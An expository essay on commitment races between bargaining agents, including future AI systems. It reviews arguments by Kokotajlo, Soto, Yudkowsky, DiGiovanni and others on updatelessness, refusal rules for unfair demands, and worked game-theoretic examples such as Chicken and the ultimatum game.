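Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that capable agents would see these disasters coming and choose better commitments. He replies that the race cuts short the thinking they would need to do so. An AI could be far better than people at mathematics and programming and still not have examined this problem. He adds that even AGIs wiser than people might make mistakes nobody has foreseen. That is true, but it is a weaker reason to avoid early commitments, because it applies equally to a decision to wait.

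When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. That would have gone badly if she could have made the threat binding. These are only anecdotes, but the first shows that someone can understand a commitment well enough to want it and still change their mind after learning more.

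The objection works best against the quarrel over fairness. An agent can learn from an introduction to bargaining theory that there are rival solutions, and it needs little further thought to see that 2 units of computing power aren't worth a war. The objection is much less convincing for the two AIs that demand 60 per cent, because each can foresee the clash and may still gamble that the other will back down. Foresight is also of limited use against unawareness, because an agent can know that it is missing something without knowing what. The ban on changing values doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence, because its developers wrote the rule.

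The April 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can easily resist the influence of counterparts it has never met by not simulating them until it has committed itself. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposed solution might work, but for a narrower reason: if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, it could stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. An agent that had found the original argument convincing and acted on it at once would have had no chance to make the same correction.

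Another objection in Kokotajlo's essay is that an AGI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments of the same form, and so would be unable to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The argument for committing early is often correct, as it was for Schelling's house buyer, who gained $4,000 by acting on it. So an AI system could accept it for sound reasons, be highly competent at everything else, and still misjudge how much it needed to learn before binding itself.

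## The bargaining power lost by waiting

An agent can reduce these dangers by learning more before it commits, but waiting can weaken its bargaining position. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that an agent gives up the chance to influence the bargain by committing if it waits to learn the other's demand before making its own.

### How information can hurt

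When an agent's decision involves nobody else, free information can't lower its expected payoff, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This doesn't hold in bargaining, because Bob's demands may depend on what he expects Alice to do with the information.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a pie of 10 units. Alice will demand 5 unless she learns Bob's demand first, in which case she will take whatever is left. Bob thinks she will learn it in time with probability q. If he demands 5, he gets 5 either way. If he demands 9, he gets 9 when she learns of it in time and nothing otherwise, so his expected payoff is 9q. Demanding 9 is therefore better if q is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. He has no reason to demand 6 or 7, since any demand above 5 succeeds only if she learns of it in time.

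The damage comes from Bob's estimate of q, whatever Alice actually knows. If he wrongly thinks she won't learn his demand, he will ask for 5, and she will lose nothing by learning it. If he wrongly thinks she will learn it, he will ask for 9, she will ask for 5, and both will get nothing.

Bob must also still be deciding. If he committed to demanding 9 units before he heard of Alice, she gets 1 unit instead of 0 by finding this out.

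### Soto's trade-off

In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that this is one case of a general trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of being updateless. If Alice's choice depends on a fact about Bob, he argued, Bob has some power over that choice. In Chicken, a driver who watches the other car and goes straight only if it swerves will never crash. But if the other driver learns of this plan, he will go straight.

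Soto then argues that thinking can have the same effect as observing. He imagines Omega offering its coin-toss bet with the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin. An agent expects to gain from a policy of paying if it doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even. If it works out the digit and acts on the answer, it will refuse to pay when the digit has gone against it, and a predictor who foresees this won't reward it when the digit has gone its way. Yet knowing the digit might be useful for something else. Soto says that an agent in a bargain might regret having even the information it gets from roughly guessing the other side's move or thinking about the other side's basic incentives.

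This step is less secure for general bargaining knowledge, which, outside acausal bargaining, gives Alice little evidence of what Bob has demanded.

Soto's argument also requires that agents can't sort useful information from harmful information in advance. If an agent knew it would need the digit only for a quiz question, it could commit to computing the digit then and forgetting it afterwards. If it knew that Omega's bet was the only situation in which knowing the digit could hurt, it could commit to paying in that case and then learn the digit freely. Real agents seldom know this much about their future. They also have many partial commitments to choose from. An agent with only three facts to learn could commit to ignoring any of eight subsets of them, and each further fact doubles that number.

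Soto concludes that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can settle which information it should act on. Each agent has to judge this from its own prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, since that decision would depend on what it had learned.

AI developers could face the same trade-off if they let a limited early process choose the policy for a more capable later one. Wei Dai points out that giving the early process more computing time makes a terrible choice less likely, but may also let it learn what other agents will do. If several developers are building such systems, each has an incentive to give the early process less time than would otherwise be best.

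### Trapped priors

Soto links commitment races to trapped priors. In this setting, a trapped prior is a set of early beliefs that gives an agent reason not to let its choices depend on what it learns later, so the agent cannot act on the discovery that those beliefs were wrong.

The earlier game of Chicken, where Alice gets +1 for winning, −1 for giving way and −10 for a crash, shows how this can happen. Suppose she thinks Bob is 95 per cent likely to swerve if she commits now. Committing is then worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 to her. If she could learn what he would do without affecting it, and then choose her best reply, she would expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so she should study him first.

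But suppose Alice also believes that Bob would notice her studying him and be more likely to drive straight as a result. If he would then swerve with probability y, studying him is worth 2y − 1, which beats committing only if y is above 72.5 per cent. If she thinks y is lower, she will commit at once.

Both of Alice's beliefs could be wrong. Perhaps Bob will swerve half the time whatever she does. Her commitment is then worth −4.5, whereas studying him would have been worth 0. She would have found this out by studying him, but her prior led her not to. Her calculation is correct given her beliefs, and she hasn't misread any evidence.

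Soto doesn't know how common such priors are. He thinks most deliberation may well be safe, and an AI system might notice this before doing anything drastic. But he worries that an AI could realise it may be in a race while its opinions about important matters are still arbitrary. Selection might favour agents that bet everything on their priors or agents that always adapt. The first kind wins a great deal against counterparts who yield but suffers badly against the rest, so it may not survive for long. The second avoids such conflicts but may gradually lose most of its resources to others.

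### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written extensively about decision theory, replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. If Alice's policy is to demand 5 whatever Bob does, she can read his demand for 9 and still ask for 5. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for a counterpart that punishes her specifically for having learned something, but argued that such a counterpart should lose by doing so.

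Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely, and said he had perhaps unfairly caricatured them as scared of information. But such an agent must still decide in advance which information its actions will depend on, and it can decide wrongly. If Alice adopts a policy of always demanding 5, it works well if Bob foresees it and asks for 5 himself, but both get nothing if he has already committed to demanding 9. A policy of adapting to Bob's demand avoids that clash but may prompt him to ask for 9. Alice has to choose between these policies before she knows which situation she is in.

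Soto's answer seems right. Yudkowsky shows that information itself needn't harm an updateless agent, but a policy based on a bad prior still can. He also claims that a counterpart should lose by exploiting what Alice learns, but this depends on her policy. Bob loses by demanding 9 if she won't adapt, but gains 4 units if she will. And Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to agents that follow CDT or EDT, since they use everything they know when they choose.

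The two also disagree about whether superintelligent agents would coordinate well enough to avoid the problem, as Yudkowsky expects. Soto compares this to Go, where a program that keeps improving will eventually beat any human, but beating a copy of itself never gets easier. Likewise, more intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a slightly larger share for themselves. The comparison weakens the assumption that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself, though it doesn't show which ability will grow faster.

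### Becoming updateless too late

Becoming updateless later does not by itself restore the bargaining power an agent lost by waiting. Suppose Alice learns on Monday that Bob has committed to 9 because he expected her to adapt. On Tuesday she studies decision theory and resolves to be updateless from then on. This won't help her with Bob. Her beliefs on Tuesday already include his demand, so the best policy given those beliefs is to accept 1. To justify demanding 5, she would have to go back to the probabilities she held before Monday.

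*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* argues that an agent that follows some decision theory X can commit now to the policy X recommends for every future situation, and so become "Son of X". This protects the agent from being swayed by facts it learns later, but gives it no reason to disregard facts it already knows. If Omega asks for the $100 before the agent has made this commitment, committing afterwards gives it no reason to pay.

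The agent's original theory still matters after the change. If Omega made its prediction before the change but asks for the money afterwards, Son of CDT refuses. Son of EDT may still pay, because it treats the change as evidence of what Omega predicted. By the same reasoning, a late reflector that started with EDT might see some reason to stand firm against a counterpart that had already predicted its behaviour, while one that started with CDT would not.

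*Disentangling four motivations* also considers reasons for acting updatelessly that can apply to facts an agent has always known. Alice might care about other possible worlds, including ones where Bob is still deciding. Or she might suspect that she is a simulation he is running to find out whether she would give in. If so, refusing could change what the real Bob demands.

The simulation argument has some appeal in bargaining, because Bob has an obvious motive to run such a test. But a coarse simulation might not choose as the real Alice would. Bob could also simulate an agent that reasons like her but has different goals, and that agent would not want to help her. Neither argument clearly extends to mathematical facts. Once Alice knows that a digit of pi is even, she has no possible world to care about in which the digit is odd. If Bob is a program whose code fixes his demand, that demand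 may also be a mathematical fact.

### Son-of-CDT and the last cent

Yudkowsky thinks an agent that starts with CDT has a deeper problem, which it can't solve even by replacing itself before it meets any rival. He argued this on Facebook in 2018 with the AI researcher Michael Cohen, who was more than 99 per cent confident that an aligned superintelligence using CDT would turn out well for humanity. Cohen reasoned that if CDT proved to be a weakness, the system could replace itself with something better before it met a dangerous rival.

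Son-of-CDT is the agent that a CDT agent would build to replace itself. Yudkowsky illustrates its weakness with the ultimatum game. As *ultimatum game* describes it, an experimenter offers $10 to two people who will play only once. The Proposer suggests how to split the money. If the Responder accepts, both get the suggested amounts, and otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose the Proposer follows CDT and the Responder follows logical decision theory (LDT). LDT is a family of theories, usually taken to include UDT, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. The Responder simulates the Proposer and sees that it would offer $9.99 if any lower offer would be refused, so the Responder adopts the policy of refusing anything lower. The Proposer predicts this policy and treats it as a fixed fact. It can get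 one cent or nothing, so it offers $9.99. *Ultimatum game* describes a milder version in which the Proposer offers $9.

Suppose the CDT agent can build a successor to play in its place. It could build a stubborn successor that never offers more than $5, or a compliant one that offers the least the Responder will accept. The table gives the successor's payoff first.

| | Responder holds out for $9.99 | Responder accepts $5 or more |
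|---|---|---|
| Stubborn successor | $0, $0 | $5, $5 |
| Compliant successor | $0.01, $9.99 | $5, $5 |

The CDT agent takes the Responder's policy as fixed. On that assumption, the compliant successor never does worse than the stubborn one and sometimes earns an extra cent, so the agent builds the compliant one. The Responder can foresee this, so it holds out for $9.99. The CDT agent sees no link between its own choice and the Responder's simulation of it. An agent that did see one might build the stubborn successor, expecting the Responder to have settled for $5. Yudkowsky concludes that the CDT agent will pass its weakness on to its successor, which will pass it on in turn.

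LDT's proponents often describe Son-of-CDT by supposing that a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7am. The successor treats predictions that others base on its code after 7am as an LDT agent would, and earlier predictions as a CDT agent would. If the Responder settles its policy only after inspecting the finished successor, the CDT agent's choice of design can causally affect that policy. Building the stubborn successor could then benefit the CDT agent. Yudkowsky answers that the CDT agent expects the Responder to ignore any such attempt and keep refusing.

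His argument therefore depends on the Responder being willing to turn down $5 from a stubborn successor that really won't offer more. Refusing would lose the Responder $5, but its willingness to refuse deters the CDT agent from building that successor. If the CDT agent doubts that willingness enough, it has reason to build the stubborn successor, because it would risk only one cent.

### Cohen's replies

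Cohen first objected that "son of CDT" is not well defined. He said it can't mean every agent created after some CDT agent, because people who follow CDT have already existed. He asked whether an LDT system would be left with one cent because its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. Yudkowsky answered that the name refers to a particular algorithm that CDT agents should all tend to build. Cohen wasn't convinced, since the best successor depends on which adversaries the CDT agent expects. He argued that if future LDT agents would treat some kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind.

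The Responder may not need to define successors by ancestry. It could simulate each agent it meets and hold out against any that would give in. But that test would not detect a stubborn successor, so this objection also depends on whether the CDT agent would build one.

Linda Linsefors, another participant, asked how the LDT agent would know the successor's history. The successor might escape exploitation if it could hide its origin, or just leave the other agent unsure about it. For example, suppose the Responder faces either a successor that would pay $9.99 if it had to or an agent that never offers more than $5. Holding out for $9.99 earns more on average than accepting $5 only if the chance of facing the successor is above about 50%. But a successor that hides how it works will also find it harder to prove that its own commitments are real.

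Cohen's other reply was that the first superintelligence might prevent any serious rival from existing, so nobody could exploit it. He acknowledged that relying on this would concede much of the argument. The reply also assumes that one system gets far enough ahead of the others. If several AI systems of similar power emerge at about the same time, as in the usual picture of a commitment race, each will have rivals that could exploit it.

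Yudkowsky thought that CDT might be adequate for a first AGI with a limited task, as long as it considered only a narrow range of topics and couldn't freely modify itself. He claims more broadly that self-improvement won't necessarily correct a system's decision theory, because agents that start with different theories can settle on different stable ones. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents preserve their properties over time and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results can help show when an agent would keep its way of deciding, but a stable agent may still bargain badly.

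Starting with LDT doesn't guarantee a good bargain either. When both players follow LDT, *ultimatum game* finds no obvious way for either to commit "logically first" and reports that nobody has derived a formal solution. If the Proposer would offer $9 to a Responder that has altered itself to accept nothing less, the Responder has a reason to alter itself that way.

### What the loss depends on

In the simple bargain over the pie, Alice loses bargaining power by waiting only if Bob is still deciding and expects her to learn his demand and adapt to it. She can't control whether he is still deciding, but she may be able to openly refuse to look at his demand. Whether she would adapt depends on her decision theory and on any policy she has already adopted.

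Alice could therefore study bargaining for years and still keep her bargaining position, if she settles on a policy before she learns Bob's demand and he takes that policy into account. But Bob may have made his prediction while she was still a CDT agent, without foreseeing that she would change, and committed to 9 expecting her to give in. If she then insists on 5, both will get nothing.

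## Whether refusing unfair demands ends the race

Bob gains by committing to 9 units only if Alice then settles for 1. Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when a counterpart seems committed. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, he compared the race to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. He had doubted that two highly intelligent agents who understood each other would be stuck with mutual defection, and had looked for a decision theory that avoided it. He suggests being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits logically first gets $9, especially since the agent with less computing power can then win.

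### The refusal rule

Alice could refuse any demand above 5. Bob would then have no reason to ask for 9, but both would get nothing if he honestly thought his fair share was 5.01. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair demands some of the time, but not often enough to make them profitable.

If Bob demands D units and Alice accepts with probability p, he expects to get pD. He can get 5 for certain by asking for 5, so demanding more leaves him worse off on average if p is less than 5/D. Alice therefore accepts larger demands with a probability just under 5/D. The table gives the limiting values, in units of pie.

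| Bob demands | Alice accepts | Bob expects | Alice expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71.4% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Because Alice stays just below these probabilities, Bob gets slightly less than 5. In the example from *ultimatum game*, a Responder who accepts an offer of $4 with 83 per cent probability leaves the Proposer with an average of $4.98 and gets an average of $3.32, so almost all the waste comes out of the Responder's share. The rule only takes away what the Proposer would have gained by being greedy, so it isn't meant as retaliation.

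An earlier version did not use randomness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. In his example, two players get 12 points each if they cooperate throughout four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and 8 each if they never do. A player who thinks 12 each is fair should refuse a deal that gives her 9 and her counterpart 14. She can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because his insistence on different terms has left him with one point less than the fair deal would have given him.

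Some waste seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste while giving agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. But some rules waste much more than others. One reader of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so Alice would accept 4 units only 40 per cent of the time. Equal division would still be Bob's best demand, but far more deals would fail. Samin replied that under Yudkowsky's rule, Alice accepts as often as possible without rewarding greed.

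Samin also applies the rule to threats. Suppose a game of Chicken has payoffs of +1 for winning, −1 for giving way and −10 for a crash, and the fair result is 0 each. If Bob commits to driving straight and Alice swerves with probability s, his expected payoff is s − 10(1 − s), which is less than the fair 0 if s is below 10/11 (about 91 per cent). Alice can therefore give way about nine times in ten and still leave him no reason to commit. Her own expected payoff against a committed Bob is then about −1.8, worse than the −1 from always swerving but much better than the −10 from a certain crash.

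### Choosing the fair share and the margin

Alice can't use the rule without deciding what is fair. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and covers only what agents should do once they have one. He acknowledges that there is no standard way to compare two agents' gains.

Agents with incompatible standards would still do better with the rule than with vows to punish each other. In the dispute over 12 units of computing power, Alice asked for 8 and Bob thought she deserved 6. Under the rule, he would accept with a probability just under 6/8, so they would run about a one-in-four risk of losing everything, whereas the vows would make war certain. A reader of Samin's post doubted that the losses would stay this small in real negotiations, which involve many issues and leave more room for disagreement. Agents could reduce the losses by revising their ideas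 of fairness after each refusal, but a counterpart could then profit by overstating what it considers fair.

Alice must also decide how far below 5/D to set her probability of accepting. *Ultimatum game* considers a Responder who accepts $3 with 70 per cent probability, leaving the Proposer with $4.90 on average. Suppose some Responders are "doves" who accept $3 with 90 per cent probability, which gives the Proposer $6.30 on average. If the Proposer can't tell the two types apart and more than 1 in 14 Responders are doves, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. So if other agents are too accommodating, Alice's policy may fail to deter Bob unless she refuses more often to make up for them.

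People seem to refuse more often than the rule requires. In one set of experimental results, they accepted $4 in 79 per cent of cases, $3 in 45 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. A Proposer who kept $9 would have averaged only $1.80. The presence of doves might make it sensible to refuse this often, but the acceptance rates alone don't show that this is why people do it.

The arithmetic also holds only if Bob's demand is final. If he can ask for 9 and then fall back to 5 when she refuses, he expects 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about 7.2 units, while Alice gets about 2.8. Samin suggests that she reject every opening demand and apply the rule only to what she believes is Bob's last offer. The reader who raised the problem still objected that a counterpart may have a legitimate reason to return with better terms, such as discovering that its alternatives were worse than it thought. Alice would need a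 way to tell this from a bargaining tactic.

### Counterparts that cannot be deterred

The rule deters Bob only if he knows of it before he commits and cares about the consequences. If he has already committed to 9, or would demand 9 whatever Alice did, the rule reduces her expected payoff from 1 to 0.56 without deterring him.

The rule may be worth following despite that loss. Suppose that, with probability s, Bob asks for 5 if he foresees that Alice will follow the rule and for 9 if he foresees that she will always give in. Otherwise he asks for 9 regardless. The rule is worth 5s + 0.56(1 − s) to her and always giving in is worth 1, so the rule is better if s is above 10 per cent. Refusing every unfair demand is worth 5s, so it beats always giving in only if s is above 20 per cent. With these payoffs, partial refusal can therefore beat always giving in even when most counterparts ignore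 it.

Discussions of this problem often compare an undeterrable counterpart to a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. Samin would treat such a rock like anyone else making a demand. A reader pointed out that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder. But if Alice swerves for boulders, Bob has an incentive to make himself look like one. Samin replied that Alice should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one created to make her swerve. *Ultimatum game* draws the same distinction between a field that yields little grain, whose harvest nobody should refuse, and a robot that someone designed to reject less than $9. The distinction makes sense in principle, but to apply it Alice has to know where the demand came from.

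A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that concealment would eventually stop working. Alice's refusal is aimed at Bob's earlier decision to turn himself into a rock, even though only the rock remains. If many greedy agents used this trick, others would begin to suspect every rock and refuse accordingly. This argument depends on agents anticipating that suspicion before they commit, because a rock can't respond to it.

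The flaw reported in the post also concerns counterparts that can no longer respond. Alice might refuse unfair demands but make an exception for any counterpart that committed itself before it could have known about the exception. Such a counterpart can't have committed in order to exploit the exception, so making it seems harmless and saves her from some clashes. But if enough agents make this exception, those that commit blindly to large demands will win, and the race will resume.

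The post uses graded punishment to deal with small overlaps between demands. In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. The process ends with 47 per cent each. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope that the other would give in, and still keep 49 if it resisted.

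But the losses grow quickly as the overlap increases. If both agents demand d per cent and punish by the same formula, each gets 200 − 3d per cent. If each demands 60 per cent, they get 20 per cent apiece and destroy the rest, and if each demands two-thirds, they get nothing. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps, but this assumes that much of the problem is already solved.

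### Wei Dai on the missing theory

Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai thought it equally plausible that agents would try to win the race as cleverly as they could, or would end up with a messy mixture of racing and cooperation.

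An ordinary decision theory needs only beliefs and goals to recommend an action. Alice's rule also needs a fair share and a way to tell which features of the world count as demands, and the formula 5/D provides neither. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, which would rule out some naive proposals, rather than deriving a solution from first principles.

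*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes part of Yudkowsky's 2013 idea. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. If these sets meet certain continuity conditions, at least one outcome is acceptable to every player, and the procedure chooses one that no other acceptable outcome improves on for everybody. In one example, each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. A player will accept less than 1.1 as long as the other's payoff drops below 0.8 by at least 0.1 for each point the player gives up. They end up with about 0.77 each, so neither profits from its self-serving standard. But the procedure takes the players' ideas of fairness as given and applies them jointly, which leaves open how agents that commit separately would come to use the same procedure.

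### DiGiovanni on the symmetry of commitment

Refusing unfair demands might not end the race, even with a fully worked-out rule for doing so. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (August 2023), DiGiovanni defines "Fair Policy" as committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The policy would solve the problem if almost every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopted it, or if counterparts could be relied on to make their best reply to it. DiGiovanni finds neither assumption plausible.

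Agents that have to commit before they can communicate would need some other reason to converge on the policy. They might all reason alike, and each conclude that if it chooses fairness, the others certainly will too. But two agents can share a decision theory and still model a bargain differently or rely on different evidence about their counterparts. Experience won't necessarily make them converge either, because the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent meets, and agents that have dealt with different populations may learn different methods.

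Alice adopts the Fair Policy so that her behaviour won't depend on Bob's demand, and Bob may reason in the same way. If he expects many agents to yield to an unconditional demand for 9, he has a motive to ignore her policy rather than make a best reply to it. Two updateless agents would then be back in the blind race that Demski described, and DiGiovanni adds that they may enter it with different priors.

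Martín Soto described how Bob could use Alice's own method against her. Bob could check what share her policy treats as fair and punish her more the further it is from the share he prefers. Her best reply would be to adopt his standard. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents won't reward attempts to outmanoeuvre them, and said he would refuse anything less than $9 from an opponent foolish enough to try. Soto replied that the refuser loses money too, and that Yudkowsky's objection to rewarding such attempts is itself an idea of fairness that other superintelligences may not share.

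DiGiovanni also doubts that the 2013 proposal would attract everyone who could benefit from it. Yudkowsky imagined each side making a series of offers that were worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until the two series met. Suppose a misaligned AI, Clippy, is confident that an aligned AI, Friendly, will back down without a fight if they don't use this procedure. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from a clash and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

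The symmetry between Alice and Bob need not be exact. DiGiovanni expects greedy demands to be less common than fair ones because fewer agents will accept them, and expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Evolution also tends to favour agents that prefer symmetric ideas of fairness. These are reasons to think refusal will often work, but an AI system with unusual values might care little about the damage from a fight and find the gamble worthwhile.

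### Kokotajlo's middle position

Kokotajlo accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument. His own claim covered only narrow consequentialists, and Yudkowsky's refuser isn't one, since it turns down money because of how the offer came about. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these situations well, but he worries that developers may build a different kind of agent. CDT, EDT and standard game theory are the accounts of rationality that experts already have, and an AI system might absorb one of them early on or find that narrow consequentialism works well enough until it is already in a race.

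Kokotajlo agrees with Dai that there may be no simple algorithm that does well among many different agents. One of his suggestions is to give an ordinary expected-utility maximiser a near-absolute constraint against being exploited, using a classifier to recognise exploitation. A cleverer adversary might find a demand that the classifier misses, and an overly sensitive classifier might reject good deals. DiGiovanni objected that the constraint doesn't protect an agent from counterparts that have already committed to harming anyone who refuses. Kokotajlo conceded this but maintained that an agent harmed in this way has not been exploited, because the other side gains nothing.

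The prospect of refusal can still change the incentives before anyone commits. Bob has a strong reason to commit to 9 if he expects to meet mostly narrow consequentialists, but if he expects many counterparts to resist, the same commitment could draw him into repeated, damaging fights. Kokotajlo is therefore fairly optimistic, but he doesn't consider the problem solved.

### When to adopt a refusal policy

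A policy of refusal is a commitment, because Alice has to keep to it even when accepting would leave her better off. Kokotajlo points out that agents have the same incentive to commit early to protect themselves as to exploit others.

In a story the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984, two people share an island, and one has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The victim escapes by openly becoming someone who ignores threats. This works only because the bomber had not already threatened to ignore such a change. If he had, the victim would have adopted the policy too late. Parfit then imagines that the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one.

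Alice could adopt a refusal policy before she studies Bob, but she would still have to choose a fair share and a margin for doves. Sensible values for both depend on the agents she is likely to meet, and if she waits until she can estimate those values well, Bob may already have committed to 9.

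## How the two costs balance in a simple game

A small made-up game shows how the risk of waiting balances against the risk of committing early. Alice and Bob are again dividing a pie of 10 units. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait or to commit early to a demand of d units, where d is more than 5. If both wait, they get 5 each. If only one commits, the other finds out and accepts the remaining 10 − d. If both commit, their demands clash and both get nothing.

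| | Bob waits | Bob commits early |
|---|---|---|
| Alice waits | 5, 5 | 10 − d, d |
| Alice commits early | d, 10 − d | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, and with d = 6 the payoffs are the same as in the earlier choice between a firm demand and one with a withdrawal clause. The game has two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other waits. Neither wastes any pie, but the agents need some way to settle who gives in. A difference between them might settle it. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) studies two competing firms that can each commit to an output or wait, and argues that the firm with lower costs will lead because committing is riskier for the other. Alice and Bob have no such difference to settle which of them commits.

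### The symmetric equilibrium

Suppose Bob commits early with probability q. Alice then expects d(1 − q) from committing, because she gets d if he waits and nothing if he doesn't. From waiting she expects 5(1 − q) + (10 − d)q. The two are equal when

q = (d − 5)/5.

Alice does better by committing if Bob commits less often than this, and by waiting if he commits more often. In the symmetric equilibrium, both therefore commit with this probability. Putting q back into either expression gives each player's expected payoff, d(10 − d)/5 units. They clash with probability q².

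| Early demand d | Each commits early | Each expects | They clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4.8 | 4% |
| 7 | 40% | 4.2 | 16% |
| 8 | 60% | 3.2 | 36% |
| 9 | 80% | 1.8 | 64% |

These numbers can also apply when no agent randomizes, with q as the share of a large population that always commits early and agents meeting at random. When the share is below q, newcomers have a reason to commit early.

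The race gets worse as the first mover's prize grows. By committing, Alice gains d − 5 if Bob waits and loses 10 − d if he has committed too. At d = 6 she could gain 1 unit or lose 4, so a fairly small chance of meeting another early committer is enough to deter her. At d = 9 she could gain 4 or lose 1. A latecomer facing a demand for 9 gets only 1 unit by giving in, so it has little to lose by committing as well.

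### Latecomers who refuse

These figures assume that latecomers always give in. If agents who wait instead follow Yudkowsky's rule, they accept a demand for d with a probability just under 5/d. Committing early then earns slightly less than 5 on average against an agent that waits, and nothing against another that commits early. Waiting earns 5 against an agent that also waits and, at d = 9, about 0.56 against one that commits early. Waiting is now better whatever the other agent does, so both wait and neither has to refuse a demand.

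The rule loses much of its effect if agents refuse too rarely. If they accept a demand for 9 units 70 per cent of the time, instead of just under 56 per cent, an early commitment earns 6.3 units on average against an agent that waits. In the symmetric equilibrium, 65 per cent of agents then commit early, compared with 80 per cent when nobody refuses. If they accept 60 per cent of the time, 40 per cent still commit early.

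In this version, an agent that waits delays only its demand. It must already have adopted its refusal policy, and its counterpart must know that policy.

### Demanding everything

The race becomes more destructive when agents choose their own demands instead of taking d as fixed. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), an early version of work published in 2008, models two negotiators who can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, they are very likely to fail to agree, and in the other two, one side takes everything.

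Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why no one makes a moderate demand. Alice gains nothing by committing to half or less, since she can get half from a flexible Bob without committing. Instead of demanding 8, for example, she could demand all 10 with probability 80 per cent and wait otherwise. If Bob is flexible, this gets her an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 units rather than 8. If Bob has committed to more than half, demanding 8 gets her nothing, while the mixture gets her whatever he has left over when she waits. She also avoids the cost of committing one time in five. The same reasoning rules out every other demand between 5 and 10.

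In the pie game, suppose committing reduces an agent's payoff by c units. When both agents can demand everything, each commits with probability 1 − c/5 and expects to get c units. If c is 0.1, each commits 98 per cent of the time, they clash about 96 per cent of the time, and each expects only 0.1 units. If c is 4, each commits 20 per cent of the time and expects 4 units. Both agents would therefore be better off if c were higher, which is a reason to worry about AI systems that can bind themselves with little loss.

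People don't seem to behave this way. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A self-interested responder who could commit before hearing the proposal should have demanded 10 euros, but responders committed to roughly half. When both players could commit at the same time, both chose about half. In the later rounds, these pairs wasted almost no money, while many deals still failed in ordinary ultimatum games without commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. An AI system without such motives would have less reason to demand only half.

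Repeated dealings might also restrain selfish agents. In Pei's main model, the latest division becomes the status quo for the next round, so accepting a bad deal sets a precedent. If the players are patient and commitments reduce their payoffs only slightly, then in some equilibria both commit to half in almost every round. But other equilibria are wasteful, and Kokotajlo is concerned with encounters whose stakes are high enough to outweigh any such precedent.

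### Commitments that may not hold

An agent may try to bind itself and fail, as Schelling's negotiators often did. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) presents the first formal model of Schelling's argument, in which unreliable commitments do not necessarily make conflict less likely. Both sides announce demands at the same time, before either knows how much it would cost to back down. If the demands clash, each side privately learns its own cost and then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer.

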